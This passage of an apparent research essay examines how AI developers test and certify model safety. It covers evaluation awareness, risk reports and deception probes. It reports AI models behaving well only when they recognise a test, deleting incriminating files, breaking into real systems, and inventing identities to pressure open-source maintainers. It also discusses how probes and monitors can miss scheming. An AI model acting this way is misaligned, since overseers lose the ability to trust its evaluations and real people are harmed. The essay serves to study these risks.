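Here s_new and s_old are the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 give a token. If they are 3 and 2, setting α to 1 adds the difference between them to Sonnet 4.5's score, giving 4. The model with this exaggerated difference mentioned testing more often, sometimes in scenarios where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned it. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore represent a scenario as a test without mentioning it.

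For the main experiment, the researchers chose 14 vectors that they suspected of representing or supporting evaluation awareness. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each vector at every token. They set the strength by hand, looking for the largest effect that didn't make the model incoherent, and discarded garbled answers.

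The tests put the model in invented situations where it could do something unethical. In one, the model has shared its employer's confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but the model could first delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nothing is logged.

| Test | Unaltered model mentions testing | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, one vector suppressed |
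|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios like the one above | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less. Suppressing ten random autoencoder features at the same strength reduced these mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so the effect wasn't just the result of pushing the model hard in any direction. The control is weaker for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers didn't scale those to the same length.

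Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's avoidance of misaligned behaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It also took the results as a sign that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned", since most versions with that awareness suppressed still behaved well and none did worse than Sonnet 4.

### From the altered model to real use

Sonnet 4.5 might misbehave less often than the measured 8–9% if the same situations were real, because suppressing a vector may do more than remove its awareness of being tested. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the unaltered model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. With one vector suppressed, it deleted them without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual even when a model misbehaves naturally. Anthropic suggests that the intervention may have degraded its reasoning. A vector could also combine awareness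 of testing with ethical concerns, though Anthropic thinks this less likely because the prompts used to create the vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour.

The true rate could also be higher, because the suppression may have been incomplete. In an earlier snapshot of the model, suppressing almost any of the vectors stopped all talk of testing, and misaligned actions increased more than in the finished model. Anthropic attributes the finished model's greater resistance after training partly to real improvement, but the model may also recognise tests in ways that none of the 14 vectors captures. Steering experiments rarely rule out that possibility.

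The comparison with Sonnet 4 is also uncertain on the first test. Nine failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%, a range that includes Sonnet 4's misbehaviour rate of about 11%. The difference is much clearer on the research test, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases.

The researchers collected ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 scenarios to find out whether the awareness matters when nobody interferes. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. So the features probably have some natural influence, but they explain little of the difference between good and bad responses.

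The experiment is more useful as a reason to doubt the behavioural result. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 scenarios would normally put the failure rate for similar scenarios below about 3%. If the model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, that limit doesn't apply to scenarios it takes to be real. Anthropic says that even perfectly understanding the model's behaviour in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough, and that developers also need to observe it in realistic, high-stakes settings.

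### Later Claude models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, leaves out the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it recognised these scenarios, and Anthropic assumed that it also recognised them when it didn't say so. So Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

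Anthropic used the method again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that researchers searched the model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, and studied the effect of suppressing that awareness. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's view that a model can be the most aligned so far and also the one whose alignment failures are most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less, so a lower rate of failure can still mean more harm.

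By June, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. According to that month's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A few well-studied cases could support this claim, because it is only about whether such awareness occurred, not how often.

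Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how they were being tested, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. But a developer who knows only that a model recognised a test can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

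### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Anthropic based its formal safety decision about Sonnet 4.5 on different evidence. Its policy sets AI Safety Levels, which require stronger protections as models become more capable. Researchers used "rule-out" tests, in which a low enough score is taken to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic said it could "confidently rule out" the abilities that would require level 4, and released the model with level 3 protections.

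The system card comes closest to a universal claim when it says that no user could get certain help from the model. To support this, the researchers gave the model tools, refined their prompts after failures and tested a version trained without refusals. But the evidence came from a sample of tasks, and the conclusion depends on the model not having deliberately underperformed on them.

Tests used to rule out dangerous capabilities stop working as models improve. On one virology test, experts averaged 22.1% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7%. Earlier Claude models had also beaten the experts' score, so Anthropic no longer used the test to rule anything out. By August 2026, models had also reached the ceiling of Anthropic's best tests of whether they could automate AI research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

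### Anthropic's risk reports

A system card describes one model or a small group of models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue for a conclusion about the danger from its models overall. In the first, a trial report titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the conclusion was also meant to cover future models within a stated scope.

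Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to mid-July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". It bases this rating on eight claims, several of which have their own supporting claims. The following claims bear most directly on hidden faults.

| Claim | Stated strength |
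|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Models have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| – judging by experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| – judging by experience with training designed to produce it | Somewhat unlikely |
| – judging by how these models were trained | Somewhat unlikely |
| – judging by the alignment assessment | Unlikely |
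| Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four lines of evidence, none of which is strong enough to support that conclusion alone. This works only if the four are at least partly independent. If two of them depend on the same tests, and a model could pass all of those tests by recognising that they are tests, the second adds little to the first.

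Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the sort of fault Model B would have with its secret prompt. It claims only that the expected harm from such faults is low, not that they are absent or even unlikely. It lists as a limitation that some of them may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The first claim in the argument is that the model's capabilities are limited, since a model that can't act covertly can't do much harm by scheming. The alignment assessment supports only one of the four arguments about pervasive misalignment. Anthropic warns that models might be better at acting covertly, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either error would weaken several of the claims.

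Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to the post on ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage. Any safety argument that relied on the classifier during those months had a false premise.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these reports, and has sometimes agreed with a report's conclusion but not its argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.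 After seeing examples in the internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted parts, but asked only for minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

By their reasoning, Anthropic's conclusion could stop holding as models become more capable. If models are safe mainly because they can't yet do serious harm, each gain in capability weakens the case for their safety, and evidence of alignment has to make up for the loss. METR made a similar judgement in November about the danger that AI will speed up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that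 they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR found that Anthropic didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

Outsiders can check these judgements only in part. For the November work, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence about the pace of its research, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

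### Incidents that the assessments missed

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test developers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. A search of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

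Anthropic first attributed the break-ins to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The models had explained away a good deal of evidence that the internet was real. Brinsa also quotes Anthropic's admission that "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us."

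A separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute led to a disagreement about newer models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainers into accepting it.

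According to Brinsa, both organisations then replayed that run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, while newer models did so in 0% to 13%. Anthropic doubts that evaluation awareness explains the difference. The institute considers this unclear, because the newer models' outputs mention being tested far more often. Steering against that awareness could provide some evidence, but if the attack rate stayed low, some of the awareness might still have survived the steering.

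### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

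Much of OpenAI's proposal is about who can stop a training run, and when. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, that each could veto the run, and that training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking a run. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

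In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on isolating the models from the internet, and has its strongest models continually try to break that isolation. Safety then depends on a whole system in which one layer can fail without disaster, so OpenAI doesn't have to claim that the model itself would never do harm.

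OpenAI's account of measuring alignment lists three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. All three rely on what the model writes and does. OpenAI plans to make the agents' searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases. The agents have already found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data, but a search that finds no misbehaviour doesn't show that the model will never misbehave.

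More testing may also help less as models learn to recognise when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but did about as well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

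### The wording of the claims

In these documents, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that a model will never do anything dangerous. Anthropic had already written in its 2024 post *Safety Cases* that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that it hoped instead to establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

| Document | What it claims |
|---|---|
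| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025) | "very likely" one of the most trustworthy systems yet released |
| Bowman and colleagues (2025) | "very low, but not fully negligible" risk |
| Anthropic, risk report (August 2026) | Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" |
| OpenAI, on measuring alignment | Exhaustive testing is "not possible", so it relies on proxies |

A comparison with earlier systems is the easiest of these claims to support, but a model can be the most trustworthy yet and still be too dangerous to release. Anthropic said in November 2026 that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

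Words like "low" and "unlikely" are also hard to prove wrong. The absence of a catastrophe is almost as consistent with a risk of one in a hundred as with one in a million. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra, who works at METR, worries that plans for outside auditors are developing faster than the science they would need.

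### Calls for certification

Those plans gained support in autumn 2026. At a summit in Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the recent incidents "early warning shots", according to Brinsa. He wants a certification process that changes with the technology and is proportionate to the risks "as we see it", and eventually an international standards body. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's Lehane (2026), calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that governments should be able to block a model's release, as he recalls in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

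OpenAI has since proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org, notes that the proposal doesn't yet say where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it.

Brinsa's main concern is who the "we" in Hassabis's phrase would be. When Anthropic and the UK institute interpreted the same replays differently, the developer's interpretation governed the release by default. Anthropic had also launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access, which the Financial Times reported was a first for one of its frontier models. Brinsa wants each certificate to cover a particular combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and to be reopened whenever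 one of these changes. An assistant that drafts emails for someone to check would then need a different certificate from an agent that sends them, even if both ran on the same model.

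## Whether certification always comes back to testing behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models sometimes recognise tests, and a model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe. This is one of the main reasons for looking inside models. But researchers also have to check their methods for looking inside, usually by comparing the results with how models behave, and that behaviour can mislead them just as it can in a test.

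Suppose researchers want to build a probe that detects deception from a model's activations. They collect 1,000 of the model's answers and label 500 honest and 500 deceptive, based on the text. But 50 of the answers they labelled honest were deceptions that nobody noticed. Using these labels would train the probe to classify such answers as honest. A probe that matched every label would score 100% for accuracy, while one that also caught the 50 unnoticed deceptions would score only 95%.

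The general argument has five steps.

1. Good behaviour in tests doesn't show how a model will behave elsewhere.
2. So a certifier uses a method that examines the model's internals.
3. The certifier needs evidence that this method gives correct results.
4. That evidence comes from how models behaved in tests.
5. So the certifier's confidence in the method rests on the kind of evidence the method was meant to replace.

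This is a regress, in which each attempt to avoid behavioural evidence leads back to it. The fourth step is a claim about what researchers do, and it describes most current methods well. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage, scores them against a label for each step a model took. Researchers score a steering vector by how much it changes a model's outputs. Barez and colleagues propose measures for judging explanations of a model's mechanisms, and many of these measures average an effect on behaviour over a sample of prompts. Another measure is whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better with the explanation than without it.

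### Grading what developers understand

In 2023 Evan Hubinger proposed evaluating how well developers understand what kind of model they have trained and why training produced it, instead of evaluating the model's behaviour. The requirements would become stricter as models became more capable. Hubinger thought this might be easier than checking a finished model for deception, because a deceptive model would try to pass the check. Developers who prevent deception from arising may never have to deal with a model that is trying to deceive them.

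The proposal needs a way to grade understanding. An evaluator could ask developers to predict what their model will do on inputs they haven't seen. Hubinger conceded that if the evaluator only measured average success on a narrow range of inputs, they would be in much the same position as someone running behavioural tests. For example, developers who knew nothing about model B's secret prompt could still perfectly predict its answers to a million ordinary prompts.

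Causal scrubbing, a more demanding way to test an explanation, has a similar weakness. An explanation implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given part of the model. Researchers swap that part's activations between those inputs and check that the model's behaviour stays the same. But they have to choose a range of inputs, and an explanation that passes on that range may fail elsewhere. A useless explanation can also pass. If every part of the model is supposed to matter to every behaviour, no inputs are interchangeable, so researchers have no swaps to make that could refute the explanation.

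### When a behavioural test is trustworthy

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger also sets out what has to be true for different evaluations to be reliable. He separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try.

| Evaluation | What has to be true | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | The model isn't gaming the test | Capability or alignment |
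| Train the model on the task by reinforcement learning, then test it | The model doesn't avoid the actions that training would reward | Mainly capability |
| Train the model on examples of the task, then test it on similar ones | The model can't manipulate how training changes it | Mainly capability |
| Evaluate how well developers understand the model | "???" | Alignment, if it can be made to work |

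Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a model can set up cloud servers and train other models on them, but never does so during training, it will look incapable. If it is trained on worked examples instead, it could keep hiding the ability only by thinking in ways that change how training affects it, which Hubinger expects to be very hard until models are well beyond human ability.

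So the evaluations he trusts most show what a model can do, but a certifier often needs to know what it will choose to do. Testing the model as it is could show this, but only if the certifier has some other reason to believe that the model isn't gaming the test. More tests of the same kind can't supply that reason, because a cautious model could assume that every situation is a test until it sees something testers can't fake. One example is the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are very hard to find but easy to check. Behavioural tests of alignment therefore need other evidence that the model isn't pretending, while methods that examine the model's internals need behavioural evidence to show that they work.

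### The missing examples of deception

The regress is most serious for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To evaluate a detector, researchers need some examples they can confidently label as strategic deception and others they can confidently label as honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks these examples.

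One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. The sleeper-agent model, with its trigger year, may be more like the opossum, and so may a model in another experiment that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded that model for favouring some nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit. A detector that catches habitual deception may miss planned deception, because the two could look quite different inside a model.

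Models also play roles. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a guard at a secret facility who has a reason to lie to the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the lie, but it also described the guard's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When researchers showed it prompts from the benchmark and asked who would write them, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

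Another test used questions about viruses, with a warning that a correct answer would help the user make a bioweapon. The model had to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to frustrate the user's plan. It is unlikely that the model meant to deceive the user, because it admitted this immediately. It may have been trying to refuse while also following the format instruction.

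A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. After the MASK role-plays, by contrast, it almost always identified itself as Gemini when told to stop. In the first case, then, its claim to be Qwen may have been an honest mistake, but a researcher who assumed that its beliefs hadn't changed would label it a lie. Questioning is a reasonable way to find out what a model believes unless the model is keeping up a lie, which is when a lie detector would be most useful.

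Smith and colleagues examine five ways round these problems.

| Workaround | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions | Researchers still have to know what it believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
| Train a known belief into a model | Researchers have to check that the model really adopted it |
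| Study deceptive behaviour in realistic tasks | Such behaviour has more possible explanations |
| Train on simple deception and hope the detector also works on strategic deception | Nobody can test whether it does |

Labels based on a model's written reasoning are sound when the model states outright that it intends to deceive. But a detector trained on them might learn to recognise only talk of deception. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes can also catch deception a model doesn't put into words, so this may be becoming less of a problem. Strategic deception remains hard to detect, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, puts methods for detecting it first among its research priorities. The review advises evaluators to vary a model's incentives and how closely people oversee it, because a strategically deceptive model should respond to such changes.

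The same difficulties affect methods that don't look inside a model. Testing whether it works to ask a model "did you just lie?" requires the same labelled examples. Smith and colleagues don't consider the problem hopeless, since biologists have identified strategic deception in some animals. They are most optimistic about models that act as well as talk. A software agent's actions can contradict what it tells its user, but when a chat model contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement expresses its belief.

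### Knowing and persuading

Some safety researchers argue that evidence of misalignment must in the end be behavioural, because nothing else will persuade people to act on it. For example, a deception probe might become unusually active whenever a model gets a fake opportunity to escape, even though the model never takes one. Withdrawing the model would be expensive, and the developer's executives would want to know what it had done. A log of the model copying its weights to another server would convince them much more easily than a graph of its activations.

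This may well be right about persuasion, but an investigator can know something without being able to convince anyone else. If the investigator has good reason to trust the probe, its activity should make them more suspicious. Evidence from inside a model can also lead to behavioural evidence. Someone who read model B's weights could work out the secret prompt, type it in and show a sceptic the poison instructions.

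Refusing a certificate also takes less persuasion than claiming that a model is scheming. A developer with worrying results can add safeguards or restrict the model's access without convincing anyone of that claim. Granting a certificate is harder, because the certifier has to convince a regulator that when a probe detects no scheming, this is evidence that the model isn't scheming. The certifier needs known cases in which the probe worked, and such examples are missing.

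### Proofs need no labels

Proofs are the clearest example of certification that doesn't come back to testing behaviour. The proofs about small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers follow from the models' weights, so they don't need labelled behaviour and would be valid even if nobody had ever run the models.

However, a proof can still depend on labelled examples. Suppose a developer proves that feature 4,021 of a model stays below a certain level on every possible prompt. Even a flawless proof would show that the model never deceives anyone only if the feature reaches that level whenever the model deceives, and researchers would have to establish that from labelled examples. Statements about exact outputs avoid this problem, because anyone can recognise the output from the text alone. So proofs can avoid relying on labelled examples, but so far only for properties much simpler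 than honesty, or for very small models.

### Evidence about training

A certifier can also learn about a model from how its developer trained it. A search of the training data can show, without running the model, that an accidental trigger like model B's is very unlikely.

The certifier also needs a rule that connects the training to safety, such as "models trained this way rarely become deceptive". Part of the rule can come from theory, which Bengio and colleagues try to provide for their predictor. The rest comes from experience with earlier models, which people judged mostly by their behaviour. If those models had faults that nobody noticed, the rule will overstate how safe the training is.

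Even so, the certifier benefits because the evidence no longer depends on whether the model being examined is honest. Researchers can study how training works in models that are too weak to fake good behaviour. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about scheming AI systems, suggests studying the ingredients of scheming separately, for example a model's awareness of its situation in one experiment and long-term goals in another, to avoid creating a schemer that could distort the results. The certifier would then have to assume that the findings also hold for stronger models that combine those ingredients.

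### Tests of an altered model

When experimenters alter a model and then test it, they still judge it by its outputs, but those outputs can provide information that more tests of the original model would not. For example, when researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, it took misaligned actions. Another thousand runs of the original test might never have produced those actions, because the model could have recognised the test every time.

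Carlsmith describes other tests of this kind. Testers want to know what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize power, but they can't safely give it one. They could build an elaborate fake, but a capable model might see through it. If they could edit the model's picture of the world directly, they could try to make it believe the opportunity was real without having to stage one. A cruder option is to add random noise to the model's weights or activations, which might disrupt whatever it does to hide its tendencies.

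As with Sonnet 4.5, researchers may not know whether an alteration removed a pretence or damaged the model's judgement. To find out, they need to understand the model's internals, and they check that understanding partly through behaviour. The regress therefore continues, but testing altered models weakens its conclusion because pretending may be harder in those conditions.

### Whether inside and outside tests fail together

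Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the deception-detector paper, once thought that interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. He now doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will achieve this for systems much more intelligent than people without a breakthrough. He still values interpretability because its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests. If they do, a deceptive model that passes one kind of test might fail the other, even though neither is reliable alone.

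The benefit of adding a second test depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the first. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss 20% of faulty models. If their misses are independent, 4% of faulty models (20% of 20%) pass both. If they miss exactly the same models, 20% still pass both, and the second test adds nothing.

Tests can share their misses even when they work in completely different ways, because some faults are harder for any test to find. Suppose three quarters of faults are easy, and each test misses 5% of those, while the rest are hard, and each test misses 65% of those. Each test still misses 20% overall. But even if the tests are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

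0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.65² ≈ 0.11

That is 11%, nearly three times the 4% that simple multiplication would give. Strategic deception is likely to be among the hard faults. If a model hides its aims well in conversation, researchers may also have few correctly labelled examples for training a probe.

To measure how often both tests miss the same fault, researchers need faults that one test missed but that they know about from another source. If they plant 100 faults and the behavioural test misses 20, they can learn about the overlap only from those 20. If the probe then catches 16 of them, the best estimate is that both tests miss 4% of faults. But the 95% range for the probe's miss rate on such faults is about 6% to 44%, so the share that both tests miss could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The estimate would also apply only to planted faults.

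Published comparisons seldom measure this overlap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. On average, the probes scored a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 91% of the time. Medium-sized language models that read the text did about as well but used much more computation. The two methods could still miss different conversations, even with similar scores. The study left open whether any dangerous state of a model can be detected only from its activations.

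*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor based on autoencoder features with a handwritten rule about sentence structure, on a task where a model has to continue a sentence with "Mary" and not "John". Raising an alarm only when both monitors agreed eliminated the autoencoder's false alarms, because the handwritten rule made none. Raising an alarm when either one did was no better than using the autoencoder monitor alone. The second result matters more to certifiers, who worry mainly about missed faults. The experiment was small and the task simple, but it shows why a certifier has to measure the benefit of a second test rather than assume it.

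### How far the study of behaviour can go

If inside methods depend on behavioural evidence, better behavioural evidence would improve them too. Carlsmith thinks the systematic study of AI behaviour could be extremely powerful. People mostly judge one another by behaviour. Someone can be confident that a close friend wouldn't commit murder, even without scanning the friend's brain or giving the friend a safe opportunity to kill.

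Researchers can run a model on a vast range of inputs and repeat each test with one detail changed, whereas experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics. Carlsmith imagines a button that displays a summary of how a model behaves on every input that is safe to test. Researchers could press it after each change to the model or its training and gradually build a theory that predicts the results. This would take far more work than people could do alone, so AI systems would have to do much of it.

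Such a theory would have to predict behaviour in situations that nobody can safely test. In Carlsmith's example, a model has learned never to press a tempting button, but it has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Researchers could keep fans of several other teams out of its training, then check whether it still leaves the button alone when it meets them. If it does, they would have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans. But a real opportunity to seize power may differ from every safe test in ways that matter, and a scheming model would behave well in those tests anyway. Carlsmith therefore doubts that behavioural methods alone can rule out scheming in a capable model that understands its situation.

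How developers use a detector also affects what its results mean. Carlsmith distinguishes between training a model to satisfy a detector and using the detector only to check models after training. Suppose 10% of the models a developer trains are deceptive, and the detector misses 20% of those and raises no false alarms. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one in the same way, the model that finally passes has a 2.2% chance of being deceptive, however many attempts it took. But if the developer trains models against the detector, the deceptive ones may all learn to evade it. If they do, a pass provides no evidence and the chance stays at 10%. Checking carries some of the same risk, because a developer who adjusts the training after each failure is also selecting, more slowly, for models that pass.

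It isn't yet clear how much methods that look inside a model add to behavioural testing. Barez and colleagues find that many researchers assume understanding how models work makes them safer, but that this assumption is largely untested. They ask whether other methods could do the same safety tasks as well. In one experiment they describe, AI agents that investigate other models got no clear benefit from current tools for reading activations. Better tools or more skilled agents might produce a benefit, but to find out, researchers would have to compare results with and without the tools on cases where they already know the answer.

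### Which forms of the regress hold

The weakest form of the regress is that researchers have to check their methods for studying a model's internals against its behaviour. This is true of probes, steering vectors and most explanations, given how researchers now grade them, but not of proofs or cases like model B, where someone could find the mechanism by reading the weights.

Even if methods that look inside a model have to be validated against its behaviour, they could still reveal things that behavioural tests miss. Doctors can validate a blood test on patients whose disease has become obvious and then use it to find the disease in people who have no symptoms. This works because the disease leaves the same trace in the blood at both stages. A probe developed on clumsy deception could detect skilful deception in the same way, if both leave the same trace in a model's activations.

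The form of this claim that matters most for a certificate is that nobody can rely on a method that examines a model's internals in cases that differ in kind from those used to check the method. This currently holds for strategic deception. Doctors can follow people who test positive and see who falls ill, but researchers have no comparable way to find out whether a model that a probe flagged, or failed to flag, was deceiving them. The obstacle is a lack of evidence rather than a logical limit, so well-understood cases of strategic deception could start to remove it.

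Certification always comes back to behaviour in the sense that a certificate is a claim about how a model would act in many different situations, most of which will never occur in a test. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps to predict what it will do. On this view, calling a model deceptive is also a claim about how it would act in those situations. Behavioural tests sample them, but a proof, a record of how the developer trained the model or a well-validated probe can also be evidence about the untested ones.
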